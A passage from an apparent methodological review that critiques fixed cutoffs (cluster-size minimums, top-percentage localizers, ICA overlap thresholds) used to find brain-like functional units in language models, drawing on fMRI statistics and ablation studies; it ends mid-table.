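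The published article implied that the problem affected all 40,000 papers in the fMRI literature. The journal first declined to print a correction, saying it concerned interpretation, not fact, but later agreed. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, Nichols estimated that about 15,000 papers had used corrected cluster inference, 3,500 of them with a first threshold of p = 0.01 or looser. Another 13,000 had not corrected for multiple comparisons at all. In a 2018 recount, about 2,500 of 23,000 papers had the worst setting.

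Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, interpreted the same results as support for random field theory. They argued that its approximations are only meant for high thresholds, and that p < 0.001 is usually high enough. They repeated the two-group comparison at that threshold, with voxels close to their original 3 mm size, and found acceptable error rates. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, also noted that the results depend heavily on the voxel size the software uses when it resamples the images.

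Other critics had called the pretend tasks unrealistic, so Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, added designs with two tasks and longer rests, including one with a different random order for each person. The error rates did not fall. In tests of a single group, the standard methods still performed poorly at p < 0.001 on data from Beijing, where permutation did fairly well. Permutation also failed in some single-group tests, especially on data from Oulu. Eklund and colleagues traced these failures to artefacts, including signals from large veins, that happened to correlate with the pretend task in many people. Removing the artefacts and testing in both directions brought the error rate back to about 5 percent.

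The dispute was about cluster sizes that software calculated from the smoothness of the data. A fixed minimum of ten voxels is not based on any such calculation, so it was already unreliable for brain images before anyone applied it to a neural network.

### Neurons have no neighbours

A voxel's neighbours are the pieces of tissue next to it. An MLP neuron's only neighbours are the neurons with the next lower and next higher index, and the index is arbitrary. Let P be a matrix that puts the neurons of one layer in a new order. Replace W_in with P W_in, b_in with P b_in, and W_out with W_out Pᵀ. The nonlinear function φ acts on each entry separately, so reordering its inputs only reorders its outputs, and Pᵀ then restores the original order:

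W_out Pᵀ φ(P W_in x + P b_in) + b_out = W_out φ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Reordering the neurons along with their weights doesn't change the model's output for any text, apart from rounding error. This also works in Llama and similar models if one reorders both projections that feed the neurons.

Suppose a layer has twelve neurons, a to l, and a contrast activates the six shown in capitals. All three orderings of the neurons give the same model.

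| Order of the neurons | Largest cluster | Kept by a minimum of three |
|---|---|---|
| a B C D e f G h i J k L | 3 | B, C, D |
| a B e C f D h G i J k L | 1 | none |
| a e B C D G J L f h i k | 6 | all six |

The usual training procedure makes all these orders equally likely, because it draws the starting weights of every neuron in a layer from the same distribution and updates them by the same rule. The expected number of clusters therefore depends on how many neurons are active, not on which ones. If a fraction a of n neurons is active, the expected number of runs of ten or more is about n(1 − a)a¹⁰. In a GPT-2 layer with 3,072 neurons, this is less than one in a billion when 5 percent are active, 1.5 when half are active and 66 when 80 percent are. A ten-neuron minimum would thus discard a small, highly selective set but keep dozens of clusters from a contrast that activates almost every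 neuron.

Reordering the coordinates of the residual stream also leaves the model's output unchanged, as long as every layer uses the new order. In many trained models, a few coordinates take values far larger than the rest, and the usual training algorithm, Adam, scales its updates separately for each coordinate, which gives the existing axes a role that rotated axes would not have. But these properties do not depend on a coordinate's position in the list. A finding about coordinate 400 can therefore be meaningful, even though it means nothing that coordinates 398 to 402 form a patch.

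Attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, divide units into real groups. A researcher can check whether selective units are concentrated in a few heads. This requires knowing which head each unit belongs to, but not any distance between units.

### Models trained on a grid

Some researchers build language models in which the distance between units is meaningful. *Topoformer* (2025) restricts connections within attention layers to nearby units. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) adds a term to the training loss that encourages spatial organisation, and applies it to vision models and two small language models, GPT-Neo-125M and NanoGPT.

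Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, also use the training loss. Their model resembles the smallest GPT-2, with 784 units in the output of each attention and MLP layer, which they place on a 28 × 28 grid. For each layer, the spatial loss is

SL = ½ (1 − corr(r, d))

where r lists the correlations between the activations of pairs of units, and d lists the inverse of the distance between the two units in each pair. The loss is 0 if correlation rises perfectly in line with closeness and 1 if the relation is reversed. To save computation, they calculate it in five randomly chosen neighbourhoods per layer at each training step. They multiply it by 2.5 and add it to the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The units' positions are shuffled differently in each layer, because otherwise the model can satisfy the spatial loss by copying one pattern upward through the network.

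The control model has the same design and training data as TopoLM but no spatial loss. It scored 0.76 on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, compared with 0.71 for TopoLM. TopoLM did slightly better on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks (0.68 against 0.65).

To find language-selective units, Rathi and colleagues ran 160 sentences and 160 strings of nonwords through the model. They blurred the activations with a Gaussian two units wide to imitate how a voxel averages over many neurons. They then ran a t-test on each unit and controlled the false discovery rate at 0.05 across all layers. They built each cluster by starting from the most selective unit and adding the most selective neighbour until no neighbour passed the threshold, then repeated this with the remaining units. They discarded clusters of fewer than 10 units, but gave no reason for that minimum and did not use a null distribution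 to set it.

Ten adjacent units on this grid do form a real patch, but whether that patch is surprising depends on how many units pass. Percolation theory, the mathematics of randomly filled grids, shows that scattered squares on a large square grid abruptly join into one giant cluster when about 59 percent of the squares are filled, or about 41 percent if squares that touch only at corners also count as neighbours. With 160 texts of each kind, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation can be significant when many units respond, so a large share of units may well pass. Clusters far larger than ten could then appear in a model with no spatial organisation, even before any blurring.

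The control model shows how much blurring contributes to measured clustering. Rathi and colleagues measure clustering without a cutoff using Moran's I, which compares each unit's value with those of its eight neighbours. It is near 0 for a random arrangement and approaches 1 when neighbours are alike. For a contrast between verbs and nouns, blurring raised Moran's I from 0.48 to 0.81 in TopoLM and from 0.11 to 0.60 in the control.

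Blurring alone accounts for the control's 0.60. Blurring independent values with a Gaussian two units wide produces a correlation of 0.71 between units side by side and 0.50 between diagonal neighbours, which averages to 0.60. TopoLM's blurred score should therefore be compared with 0.60, not 0. The unblurred scores of 0.48 and 0.11 are better evidence that the spatial loss worked. The human brain map used for comparison scores 0.96, but some of that smoothness comes from blood flow and image processing.

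### A null for clusters that training produces

Randomly reassigning the units' positions would give a poor null distribution for TopoLM. It would destroy the smoothness that the spatial loss created, so almost any map from the trained model would look significantly clustered. The test would confirm that the spatial loss had made the maps smooth, but it would provide little evidence about language.

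Topoformer's map is smooth but not very selective. When Rathi and colleagues applied the verb-noun contrast to it, Moran's I was 0.66 before blurring, higher than TopoLM's, yet only about 11 percent of its units responded significantly. TopoLM's spatial loss produces stronger clusters for some contrasts than for others. With a second set of words, Moran's I was 0.80 for concrete verbs against concrete nouns and 0.23 for abstract verbs against abstract nouns.

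A suitable null keeps the trained model and its grid and shuffles the sentence and nonword labels across the 320 texts. The researcher then applies the same blurring and thresholds and uses the maximum statistic method, with cluster sizes in place of voxel values. The null maps therefore have whatever smoothness the loss and the blurring produced, including any long tail. The test assumes that the texts are independent, and it does not replace a minimum effect size.

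Passing this test would show that the difference between sentences and nonwords produces a larger patch than chance differences between texts do, but not that language is special. The loss brings correlated units together whatever they respond to, so a contrast between long and short texts, or between two topics, might produce patches just as large. To claim that language is special, a researcher would have to compare its clusters with those from many other contrasts in the same model, and do so in several models trained from different seeds.

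Researchers face a similar problem when they describe the brain as a network, with regions as nodes and correlated activity as links. Two regions that are both close to a third are often close to each other, so if nearby regions are correlated, the network contains many triangles even without special wiring. Slow fluctuations over time add to the problem, because two slow series can easily drift together by chance. In *Functional brain networks reflect spatial and temporal autocorrelation* (2023), Shinn and colleagues found that the similarity between nearby places and between nearby moments explains many measures of network structure. A null that freely shuffles places or moments removes this autocorrelation, so comparing data with it can make ordinary smoothness look like complex organisation.

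Surrogate maps avoid this by randomising a map while approximately preserving its smoothness. The software BrainSMASH starts from the map's variogram, which plots how much pairs of points differ against the distance between them. In a smooth map, near pairs differ less than far pairs, so the curve rises. BrainSMASH generates random maps with nearly the same curve, and the researcher checks whether the real map matches a second map better than these surrogates do. *Macroscale intrinsic dynamics are associated with microcircuit function*, a study of epilepsy, used this method to compare changes in brain activity with changes in a simulated model of local circuits. The correlations were −0.72 in one form of epilepsy and −0.80 in another, and both remained significant at p < 0.001.

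The same method would suit a comparison of two maps on TopoLM's grid, for example to test whether the units that prefer sentences to nonwords also prefer verbs to nouns. Both maps are smooth, so they have far fewer than 784 independent values and can match by chance. An ordinary MLP layer has no distances between neurons, which a variogram requires. A researcher can instead compare two maps by shuffling the neurons of one map within the layer, because every order of the neurons was equally likely.

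## Studies that select units with a functional localizer

A functional localizer ranks voxels without using the distances between them, so it is easier to apply to the units of a language model than a cluster-size rule is.

### The language localizer in people

The standard language localizer compares sentences with lists of pronounceable nonwords. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* gives the example sentence "nobody could have predicted the earthquake in this part of the country" and a nonword list that begins "u bizby acworrily midaral". In the most common version, twelve words or nonwords appear one at a time for 450 milliseconds each, and the participant then presses a button, which helps them stay awake. The task takes two runs of about six minutes each. Both conditions involve looking at letters and reading, so the difference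 between them should mainly reflect word meaning and grammar.

With a localizer, researchers analyse each person separately. They first find the person's language areas and then measure how those areas respond to something new, such as computer code. Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022) combined localizer maps from 806 people in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*. They warn that averaging across people can mix the language network with other networks, because its location varies from person to person.

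The usual cutoff is the top 10 percent. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes a procedure that starts from six parcels, which are large regions where the localizer tended to produce activity in 220 earlier participants. Within each parcel, the researcher keeps the 10 percent of voxels with the highest t-values for sentences compared with nonwords in each participant.

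A percentage threshold has a practical advantage over a p-value because it gives everyone a region of the same size. Scans differ in noise, so a fixed p-value would give a large region in someone who lay still and a small one, or none, in someone who moved or dozed off. Kube, Thomas and colleagues (2025) study language mapping before brain surgery. They consider the usual clinical thresholds arbitrary, so they compared two methods of analysis in *Subject-specific Functional ROIs Enhance Reliability in Language FMRI*. *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization* cites evidence that top-10-percent regions resemble those from a fixed significance threshold, so the choice between a percentage and a p-value may not matter much in healthy adults.

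A disadvantage of a percentage cutoff is that it can admit voxels that barely respond. Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, looked for language areas outside the classic ones by taking the top 20 percent of voxels across the whole brain in each of 706 people. The selected voxels had an average t of 2.02, but the weakest one in each person averaged only 0.92, which corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.18. They chose a loose cutoff to avoid missing weak areas, then relied on agreement across participants rather than individual t-values, dropping any location that fewer than a tenth of the participants shared. Starting from the top 10 percent produced similar parcels.

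### The localizer in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same localizer to language models. They studied 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used ten for language and ten for reasoning and social tasks, with two in both groups.

Each model in the language experiment read 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve nonwords from the human studies. The researchers recorded the residual stream after every layer, at the last token of each text. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 4,096 coordinates, which gives 131,072 units. For each unit they compared the size of the activation, ignoring its sign, with Welch's t-test:

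t = (m_S − m_N) / √(v_S/240 + v_N/240)

Here m_S and v_S are the mean and variance over the sentences, and m_N and v_N are those over the nonword strings. Unlike the ordinary t-test, Welch's version does not assume that the two variances are equal. The 1 percent of units with the highest t-values made up the model's "language network", which had 1,310 units in Llama-3.1-8B.

The 1 percent cutoff is not derived from the 10 percent cutoff used in humans. A language model has no parcels from earlier participants, so the ranking covers the whole network.

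AlKhamissi and colleagues cut each text to at most 12 tokens, which makes the contrast between sentences and nonwords less clean than it is in people. Tokenizers usually split nonwords into several pieces, so 12 tokens may cover most of a sentence but only the first few nonwords, and the last token of a nonword string is often a fragment. Some of the selected units may therefore respond to the difference between whole words and fragments.

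The researchers then tested the selected units by ablation, which means setting units to zero or another fixed value to see how the model's behaviour changes. As a control, they ablated the same number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, and averaged the results over three draws. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" with its language units ablated, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" with the random units ablated.

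The models also took BLiMP, GLUE and SyntaxGym, a second grammar benchmark. The intact models averaged 73.3 points. Averaging the published scores over all ten models gives these losses:

| Share of units ablated | Points lost, language units | Points lost, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.25% | 17.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5% | 25.5 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 28.5 | 2.4 |

Removing the language units did more damage in every model, though by very different amounts. Gemma-2B lost 24 points when the researchers removed 46 units, while Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 2 points when they removed 163.

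### What a fixed percentage can establish

The number of selected units is an input to the analysis, not a result, because the top 1 percent of 131,072 units is always 1,310 units. The number would be the same in an untrained network with random weights, or for a contrast between two random halves of the same list of sentences.

The researchers chose the 1 percent figure, but people can easily mistake it for a finding. The researchers acknowledge in the paper that it may not match the true number of specialised units for reasoning and social tasks. AlKhamissi, the first author, told EPFL, the Swiss university where he works, that the key surprise was that "probably less than 100 neurons or so – about 1% of units" seemed extremely relevant to language. However, 1 percent is between 368 and 2,048 units in the ten models. Disabling fewer than 100 units did cause large losses in some models,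 such as Gemma-2B, and that is a real finding.

Low p-values among the selected units do not show that those units distinguish the two kinds of text either. If no unit did, the top 1 percent would still have one-sided p-values below about 0.01, because the ranking selects the most extreme chance results.

Using a percentage to choose units is still reasonable, because the cutoff only decides which units to examine, and ablation then provides the evidence about what they do. For that purpose a fixed percentage is better than a p-value. A significance threshold would select more units in some models than in others, and more in every model as the researcher added texts, so differences in damage could reflect differences in how many units were ablated. With a fixed percentage, the selected set and its control always have the same size. A badly chosen percentage would also tend to hide a real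 effect rather than create a false one, because too large a set includes many irrelevant units and too small a set leaves out important ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues found a large gap at all four sizes they tried, so their main conclusion does not depend on the choice of 1 percent.

For the same reason, ablation cannot show that the network ends at 1 percent. If a unit's importance for language declines gradually as its t-value falls, the top 0.125 percent, the top 1 percent and the top 3 percent would all be more important on average than a random set, and all would pass the test. The losses in the table look like this kind of decline. Removing the first eighth of the set accounts for 12.3 of the 28.5 points lost, and removing the second half adds only 3. The smaller loss from the second half does not mark a boundary, because several models were already close to guessing. BLiMP offers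 two choices per question, so guessing scores 50, and four of the ten models scored below 54 with 1 percent of their units removed.

The conclusion also depends on the control. Zeroing random units shows that the damage does not come from removing just any 1 percent of the network, but random units may differ from language units in other ways, such as typical activation size. Zeroing an unusually large residual stream coordinate changes the model more than zeroing a typical one, regardless of what either responds to, and a random draw will usually contain few large ones. A stricter control would use random units that match the language units in typical activation size.

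This experiment also can't show that the units serve only language. People with damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic, but AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a language model receives every task as text, so it can't do any of them without its language units. Losing these units would therefore have the same effect whether they support language specifically or everything the model does.

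### Reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the method for two other brain networks. The multiple demand network responds more to hard tasks than to easy ones, across many kinds of task. To find its counterpart in language models, they compared 100 hard arithmetic problems, such as 151 + 192, with 100 easy ones, such as 7 + 15. The theory of mind network is active when people think about what others believe or want. Its localizer compares ten stories in which someone holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or text is out of date. For both contrasts, the researchers averaged activations over all the tokens of a text and again selected the top 1 percent of units.

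Ablating the multiple demand units lowered scores on MATH, a test of mathematical problems, by an average of 3.2 points across ten models, while ablating random units lowered them by 1.8. The difference exceeded two points in only three models: Phi-3.5-Mini, Llama-2-13B and Gemma-1.1-7B. If the units resembled the brain network, the losses should grow with difficulty, and AlKhamissi and colleagues report this pattern in the same three models. The published scores show it clearly only in Llama-2-13B, which gained 3 points on the easiest questions and lost 6 on the hardest. Phi-3.5-Mini lost 14 points on the easiest and 5 on the hardest. Some of the other models started near the 25 percent expected from guessing, so their scores could hardly have dropped.

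For theory of mind, the overall losses on ToMi, which asks where a character will look for an object, were almost identical, at 4.9 points for the selected units and 4.8 for the random units. On the questions about false beliefs, the loss was somewhat larger for the selected units (10.8 points against 7.9). The researchers count four of the ten models as having specialised units.

The percentage of units removed affected whether the localizer appeared to work in at least one model. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that the theory of mind localizer failed in Phi-3.5-Mini. With 1 percent of units removed, the model's accuracy on false-belief questions fell from 51 to 18 percent, whether the localizer selected the units or they were chosen at random. With 2 percent removed, accuracy was 7 percent without the selected units and 28 percent without the random ones. Although the 2 percent result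 looks like specialisation, three random draws are clearly too few for a stable comparison, because the score after random removal rose by 10 points when twice as many units were removed.

A larger test used the same 20 stories and a similar arithmetic contrast on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* compares the top 1 percent of units with 15 random draws and with the bottom 1 percent, which have the lowest activation for the task. The top units did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any of six benchmarks. On MATH, the bottom units did significantly more damage than the top ones. On all three theory of mind benchmarks, the units from the arithmetic localizer did more damage than those from the theory of mind localizer.

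With 11 models, a test can miss a modest difference, so the lack of significance alone would not rule out specialised units. The reversals are stronger evidence against the selection method. If units chosen for arithmetic matter more for reading about beliefs than units chosen for beliefs, the ranking is not identifying units specialised for beliefs. The small number of stories may be part of the problem, because with ten of each kind, a few unusual stories can put a unit in the top 1 percent.

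### Grammar at three percentages

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) used the method for finer distinctions. The BLiMP benchmark covers 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". For each phenomenon in each of seven models, the researchers selected the 1 percent of units that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

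To check whether the selection was repeatable, they first split the 1,000 pairs in half, selected units from each half and counted how many units the two sets shared. The overlap ranged from 63 to 95 percent, depending on the phenomenon. Two sets that each contained a random 1 percent of the units would share about 1 percent of their members.

They also repeated the whole analysis with no real contrast, using only grammatical sentences and labelling half of them "ungrammatical". The rule still selected 1 percent of units from each half of the data, but the two sets shared only 1.03 percent of their members, almost exactly the chance level. Either set alone would have looked like any other result of the method, so comparing the two was essential.

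For the ablation test, they selected units with one half of the pairs and measured accuracy on the other half. They did this at three percentages and also tried replacing activations with an average value instead of zero:

| Ablation | Points lost, selected units | Points lost, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
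| 1%, set to average | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Removing the selected units did more damage than removing random units each time, but at 5 percent the difference nearly disappeared. The structure of the residual stream probably explains much of this. Setting a coordinate to zero after one layer erases whatever earlier layers had stored there. In a model with 30 layers, removing a random 1 percent of units erases about 26 percent of the coordinates at least once, since 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26. Removing 5 percent erases about 79 percent of them. At that level the random control also damages most of the stream, so this kind of ablation is informative only for small sets of units.

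The averages also hide large differences between models. At 1 percent, Gemma-3-4B lost 20.9 points and DeepSeek-LLM-7B lost 0.8. Losses were not significantly larger for phenomena with more repeatable units, so a unit can respond reliably to a grammatical error without contributing much to the model's judgement.

The study's main claim concerns agreement, the matching of forms such as a plural subject and a plural verb. Of the units selected for one type of agreement, 15 to 23 percent were also selected for other types, but only 6 to 8 percent were also selected for phenomena unrelated to agreement. The pattern was similar at cutoffs of 0.5 and 5 percent. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs to make sentences odd in meaning but still grammatical. The units selected for these oddities had a 13 percent overlap with the agreement units, less than the overlap between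 types of agreement but more than the overlap with other grammatical phenomena. This weakens the main claim somewhat, because part of what the agreement units share may be a response to an unexpected word.

### A significance test with a cap

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, also studied theory of mind, but with far more material. They had GPT-5 write 100 new stories for each condition, modelled on those from four fMRI studies, and tested 20 language models. They first select the units that differ significantly between the conditions at 0.05, after correction for multiple comparisons. If more than 1 percent of units pass, they keep only the 1 percent with the largest absolute t-values.

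When the cap applies, the significance level doesn't affect which units are selected. Suppose 20 percent of the units in Llama-3.1-8B pass the test, or 26,214 units. The cap keeps the 1,310 with the strongest responses and discards the other 24,904. Changing the level from 0.05 to 0.01 would not change the set as long as at least 1,310 units still passed. The discarded units also passed the test, so their exclusion doesn't show that they are unresponsive.

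The first step is still a useful safeguard. On a contrast with no real difference, such as the relabelled grammatical sentences, a corrected test would usually return no units, whereas selecting by percentage alone returns a full set. An untrained network might still pass the test, because sentences and nonword lists contain different tokens and can produce different activations even with random weights.

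Tsvilodub and colleagues also used a stricter localizer, which requires a unit to respond more to every type of theory of mind story than to every type of control story. For stories about beliefs, there are two target types and four control types, so a unit's score is the lowest t-value from the eight comparisons. When they combined these stories with a set about irony and deception, often fewer than 1 percent of units passed. In those cases, the significance level determined how many units were selected. That number is meaningful only in a limited sense, since it would grow with more stories.

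As a control, the team ablated the same number of units from those with no significant difference, choosing the ones with the smallest t-values. Across all models and localizers, removing the selected units lowered theory of mind scores by 0.25 on the regression model's scale. This was 0.06 more than the loss from removing the control units, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.02 to 0.11. The effect is therefore probably real, but removing the least responsive units caused about three quarters as much loss. For five of the eight localizers, removing the selected units did not lower scores credibly more than removing the controls. The positive result came mainly from stories about beliefs and stories about economic games.

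### Circular analysis

A localizer can also make random noise look like a real effect if the researcher uses the same texts to select units and to measure their responses, which statisticians call circular analysis. Suppose every unit's response is random noise, and the researcher picks the 1 percent of units that responded most strongly to sentences. Measured on the same texts, those units will appear to respond more strongly to sentences because the researcher chose them for doing so.

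The spurious difference is larger when there are fewer texts. In pure noise, the top 1 percent of t-values average about 2.7 with 240 texts of each kind. Dividing by √120 gives an apparent difference of about 0.24 standard deviations. With ten stories of each kind, the average is about 3.0, and dividing by √5 gives about 1.35 standard deviations, which would normally count as a very large effect. On new texts, the expected difference is zero in both cases.

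The remedy is to select units with one set of stimuli and measure them with another, as Lipkin and colleagues describe for the method in people. AlKhamissi and colleagues did the same to test the language units. On new texts, the units responded most to sentences and least to unconnected nonwords, with scrambled words and nonsense sentences in between, which is the same order as in the human language areas. They also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic, computer code and random characters. Random units had a different profile. Because none of these texts were used to choose the units, their stronger response to sentences is evidence of selectivity.

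Tsvilodub and colleagues divided their stories into ten parts, used nine to select units and the tenth to test those units, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. The difference was significant in at least eight of the ten rounds with the simple localizers, but in only five to seven with the stricter ones, so stricter selection was less stable.

Held-out texts guard against noise only to the extent that they differ from the texts used to select the units. BLiMP's sentences come from templates, so the two halves of a phenomenon share sentence patterns and much of their vocabulary. A unit that responds to a quirk of the template would pass the split-half test and could affect accuracy on the held-out half. Kryvosheieva and colleagues therefore selected units again with three other collections of sentences. The overlap with the BLiMP units was significantly above chance, although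 one collection had so few sentences that the units selected from its two halves overlapped less with each other than the units selected from the full collection overlapped with the BLiMP units.

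## Studies that extract networks with independent component analysis

Unlike a localizer, independent component analysis (ICA) doesn't require researchers to choose a contrast in advance. It groups units whose activations rise and fall together, and researchers interpret the groups afterwards. Neuroscientists often use ICA on scans of people at rest, where there is no task for a linear model to test.

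### From a table of activations to a set of units

ICA treats each column of the activation table as a mixture of a few hidden signals. If x_ti is the activation of unit i at token t, the model is

x_ti = s_t1 a_1i + s_t2 a_2i + … + s_tK a_Ki

where K is the number of components, s_tk is the strength of component k at token t, and a_ki is the weight of unit i in that component. The weights of one component, one for each unit, form its map. In fMRI there is one weight per voxel, so the map is a picture of the brain. If component 3 is strong at digits and weak elsewhere, the units with large weights in map 3 are the ones that respond to digits. A unit that responds to both digits and line breaks can have large weights in two maps.

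Many choices of s and a reproduce the same table, so ICA adds the condition that the sources must be as statistically independent as possible. A mixture of independent signals usually looks more like a bell curve than the signals themselves do. The algorithm therefore removes correlations from the data, puts everything on the same scale, and rotates the result until the components are as far from a bell curve as possible. The search usually starts from a random guess, so two runs can give different components. *Early cerebral amyloid angiopathy-related pathology is associated with localized functional brain connectivity*, a study of blood vessel disease in the brain, avoids this problem by using ten published network templates.

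The researcher also has to choose K, the number of components. *Tumor lesions in the supplementary motor area may induce large-scale sensorimotor and cognitive network alterations* uses 40 components and labels them by inspection, with help from brain atlases. *FNF* states that neuroscience has no universally correct value for K and that researchers usually rely on experience to choose it.

Nearly every unit has some weight in every map, so researchers need a cutoff to decide which units belong to a network. *Spatial-Temporal Convolutional Attention for Mapping Functional Brain Networks* (2022) converts brain maps to z-scores and uses a threshold of 3.6. These z-scores compare each voxel with the others in the same map, not with what would be expected if there were no network. If the weights followed a bell curve, about 3 in 9,216 would lie more than 3.6 standard deviations from the mean.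 But ICA favours components that do not follow a bell curve, so that figure can't be used to estimate the false-positive rate.

### Ten templates and an overlap of 0.2

Yiheng Liu and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an applied this procedure to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*. They recorded what each MLP adds to the residual stream, so a unit in their study is one residual stream coordinate at one layer. GPT-2 has 12 × 768 = 9,216 units and ChatGLM3-6B has 114,688.

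The texts were news articles, Wikipedia entries, mathematics problems and computer code. The researchers pooled 100 texts from each dataset and extracted ten group maps as templates. They then extracted ten components from each of 100 further texts per dataset. To compare a component with a template, they reduced both maps to sets of units and calculated the intersection over union (IoU), the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. They counted an IoU above 0.2 as a match. The paper does not state the cutoff used to reduce the maps to sets.

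Adding up the published counts over the ten templates gives these totals, each out of 10,000 comparisons:

| Model | News | Wikipedia | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 294 | 743 | 658 | 1,021 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 178 | 173 | 111 | 186 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

The researchers concluded that language models contain functional networks similar to those in the brain. They proposed that ChatGLM3 had only 19 matches because larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components from a short text are too few to recover the templates. They did not take the low count as a sign that ChatGLM3 has fewer networks.

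In GPT-2, 208 components from the 100 Wikipedia texts matched the first template, so some texts had several components that matched it. For code, there were 1,021 matches but only 1,000 components, so some components matched more than one template. If an IoU above 0.2 meant that two maps showed the same network, some texts would contain the same network more than once. It is more likely that the maps differ but share some units.

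The researchers based the 0.2 cutoff on their experience in neuroscience and on their impression that maps above it "appear reasonably similar on subjective visual inspection". A lenient cutoff is reasonable for brain maps because alignment between people is imperfect. If a region is a simple strip and a second scan shows it shifted by a fraction d of its width, the IoU is (1 − d)/(1 + d). It stays above 0.2 until the shift reaches two thirds of the width, and the two strips would still look alike. Even so, IoU values for brain maps can be much higher. *Discovering Dynamic Functional Brain Networks via Spatial and Channel-wise Attention* (2022) reports averages from 0.41 to 0.51.

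Within one language model, unit 300 is the same unit for every text, so misalignment cannot explain a low IoU between two maps. If two equally large maps have an IoU of 0.2, they share a third of each map's units.

The cutoff also makes the count very sensitive to how finely ICA divides the units. Suppose ICA on a single text splits a template into m equal parts, so that each part has an IoU of 1/m with the template. Four parts would all match, at 0.25 each, but if there were five, each would score exactly 0.2 and none would match. Differences in size also limit the IoU, which can't exceed the smaller set's size divided by the larger's. In one ChatGLM3 example, the ten networks ranged from 761 to 4,016 units, so the IoU between the smallest and the largest could be at most 0.19, even if one contained the other.

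This supports the researchers' view that few matches don't necessarily mean few networks. It doesn't show that ChatGLM3 divides its functions more finely, since unstable components or texts that are too short for a larger model would also reduce the count. Repeating the comparison with more components would help separate these explanations. The researchers extracted up to 512 components for another experiment, but they report template matches only for ten components. The brain tumour study faced the same difficulty. Its ICA mostly produced parts of networks, so its researchers decided not to compute overlap scores.

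Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, had a more objective way to choose K, the number of components. They used ICA to decide which MLP neurons to keep when shrinking a model, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In a small trial on Vicuna-7B, perplexity was 22.3 with 10 components, 21.7 with 20, 23.2 with 64, 18.9 with 128, 18.5 with 256 and 20.2 with 512. They chose 128 and suggested that ICA may have failed to converge at 512. Because a neuron's network can depend on the texts, they ran ICA on many groups of 40 texts and combined the resulting sets.

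### The chance level of an overlap

The IoU that two unrelated sets reach by chance depends on their size. Suppose each set contains a random fraction p of n units. They share p²n units on average, and together they cover (2p − p²)n, so the IoU is close to

p²n / [(2p − p²)n] = p / (2 − p)

One of the GPT-2 networks that the researchers later masked contains 37 of the model's 9,216 units (p = 0.004). The IoU expected by chance between two sets of that size is about 0.002. The chance IoU is 0.05 when each set covers a tenth of the units, and it reaches 0.2 only when each covers a third.

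By this standard, a cutoff of 0.2 is extremely strict. Two sets of 37 units must share at least 13 to exceed it, while random sets would share 0.15 on average. The chance of random sets sharing 13 is less than one in 10²⁰, so random selection cannot explain even the 19 matches in ChatGLM3.

However, the formula assumes that every unit is equally likely to enter a map. Suppose instead that 15 units enter every map because their activations are unusually large, and the other 22 units in each map are random. Two such maps share slightly more than 15 of their combined 59 units, so their IoU is about 0.26. They would count as a match even though their other 22 units overlap only by chance.

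In general, if unit i enters a map with probability p_i, two unrelated maps have an IoU of about

Σ p_i² / Σ (2p_i − p_i²)

A researcher can estimate each p_i from how often the unit appears across many maps. This gives a better null than p/(2 − p) because it accounts for units that appear in almost every map. The estimate should come from components that have no reason to match, such as different components of different texts. Otherwise, a network that does recur would raise its own chance level.

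### Masking the networks

The researchers also tested whether removing the networks lowers the model's performance. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on each of eight tasks, then masked ten networks by setting their units to zero. The average score fell from 76.6 to 58.0. As a control, they masked a random 15 percent of all units (1,382 units), which lowered the average only to 75.3. The ten networks together covered less than 2 percent of the model, so the number of masked units can't explain the difference.

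In Qwen2.5-3B, masking the networks reduced accuracy to zero on five of seven tasks. Some of these tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent. A score of zero suggests that the model stopped producing usable answers rather than losing a particular skill. ChatGLM3 did nearly as badly. The paper gives no random-control scores for either model. Its only random-control example for them is a fluent news summary that ChatGLM3 wrote with a random 15 percent of its units masked.

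The size of a network did not predict the damage. When the researchers masked ChatGLM3's largest network, with 4,016 units, the model still wrote a mostly accurate summary of the article. When they masked another with 2,590 units, it wrote only "The international". The same was true of GPT-2 on AG News, a test of sorting news articles by topic, where the intact model scored 86.1 percent:

| Network | Units | Accuracy after masking (%) |
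|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 85.4 |
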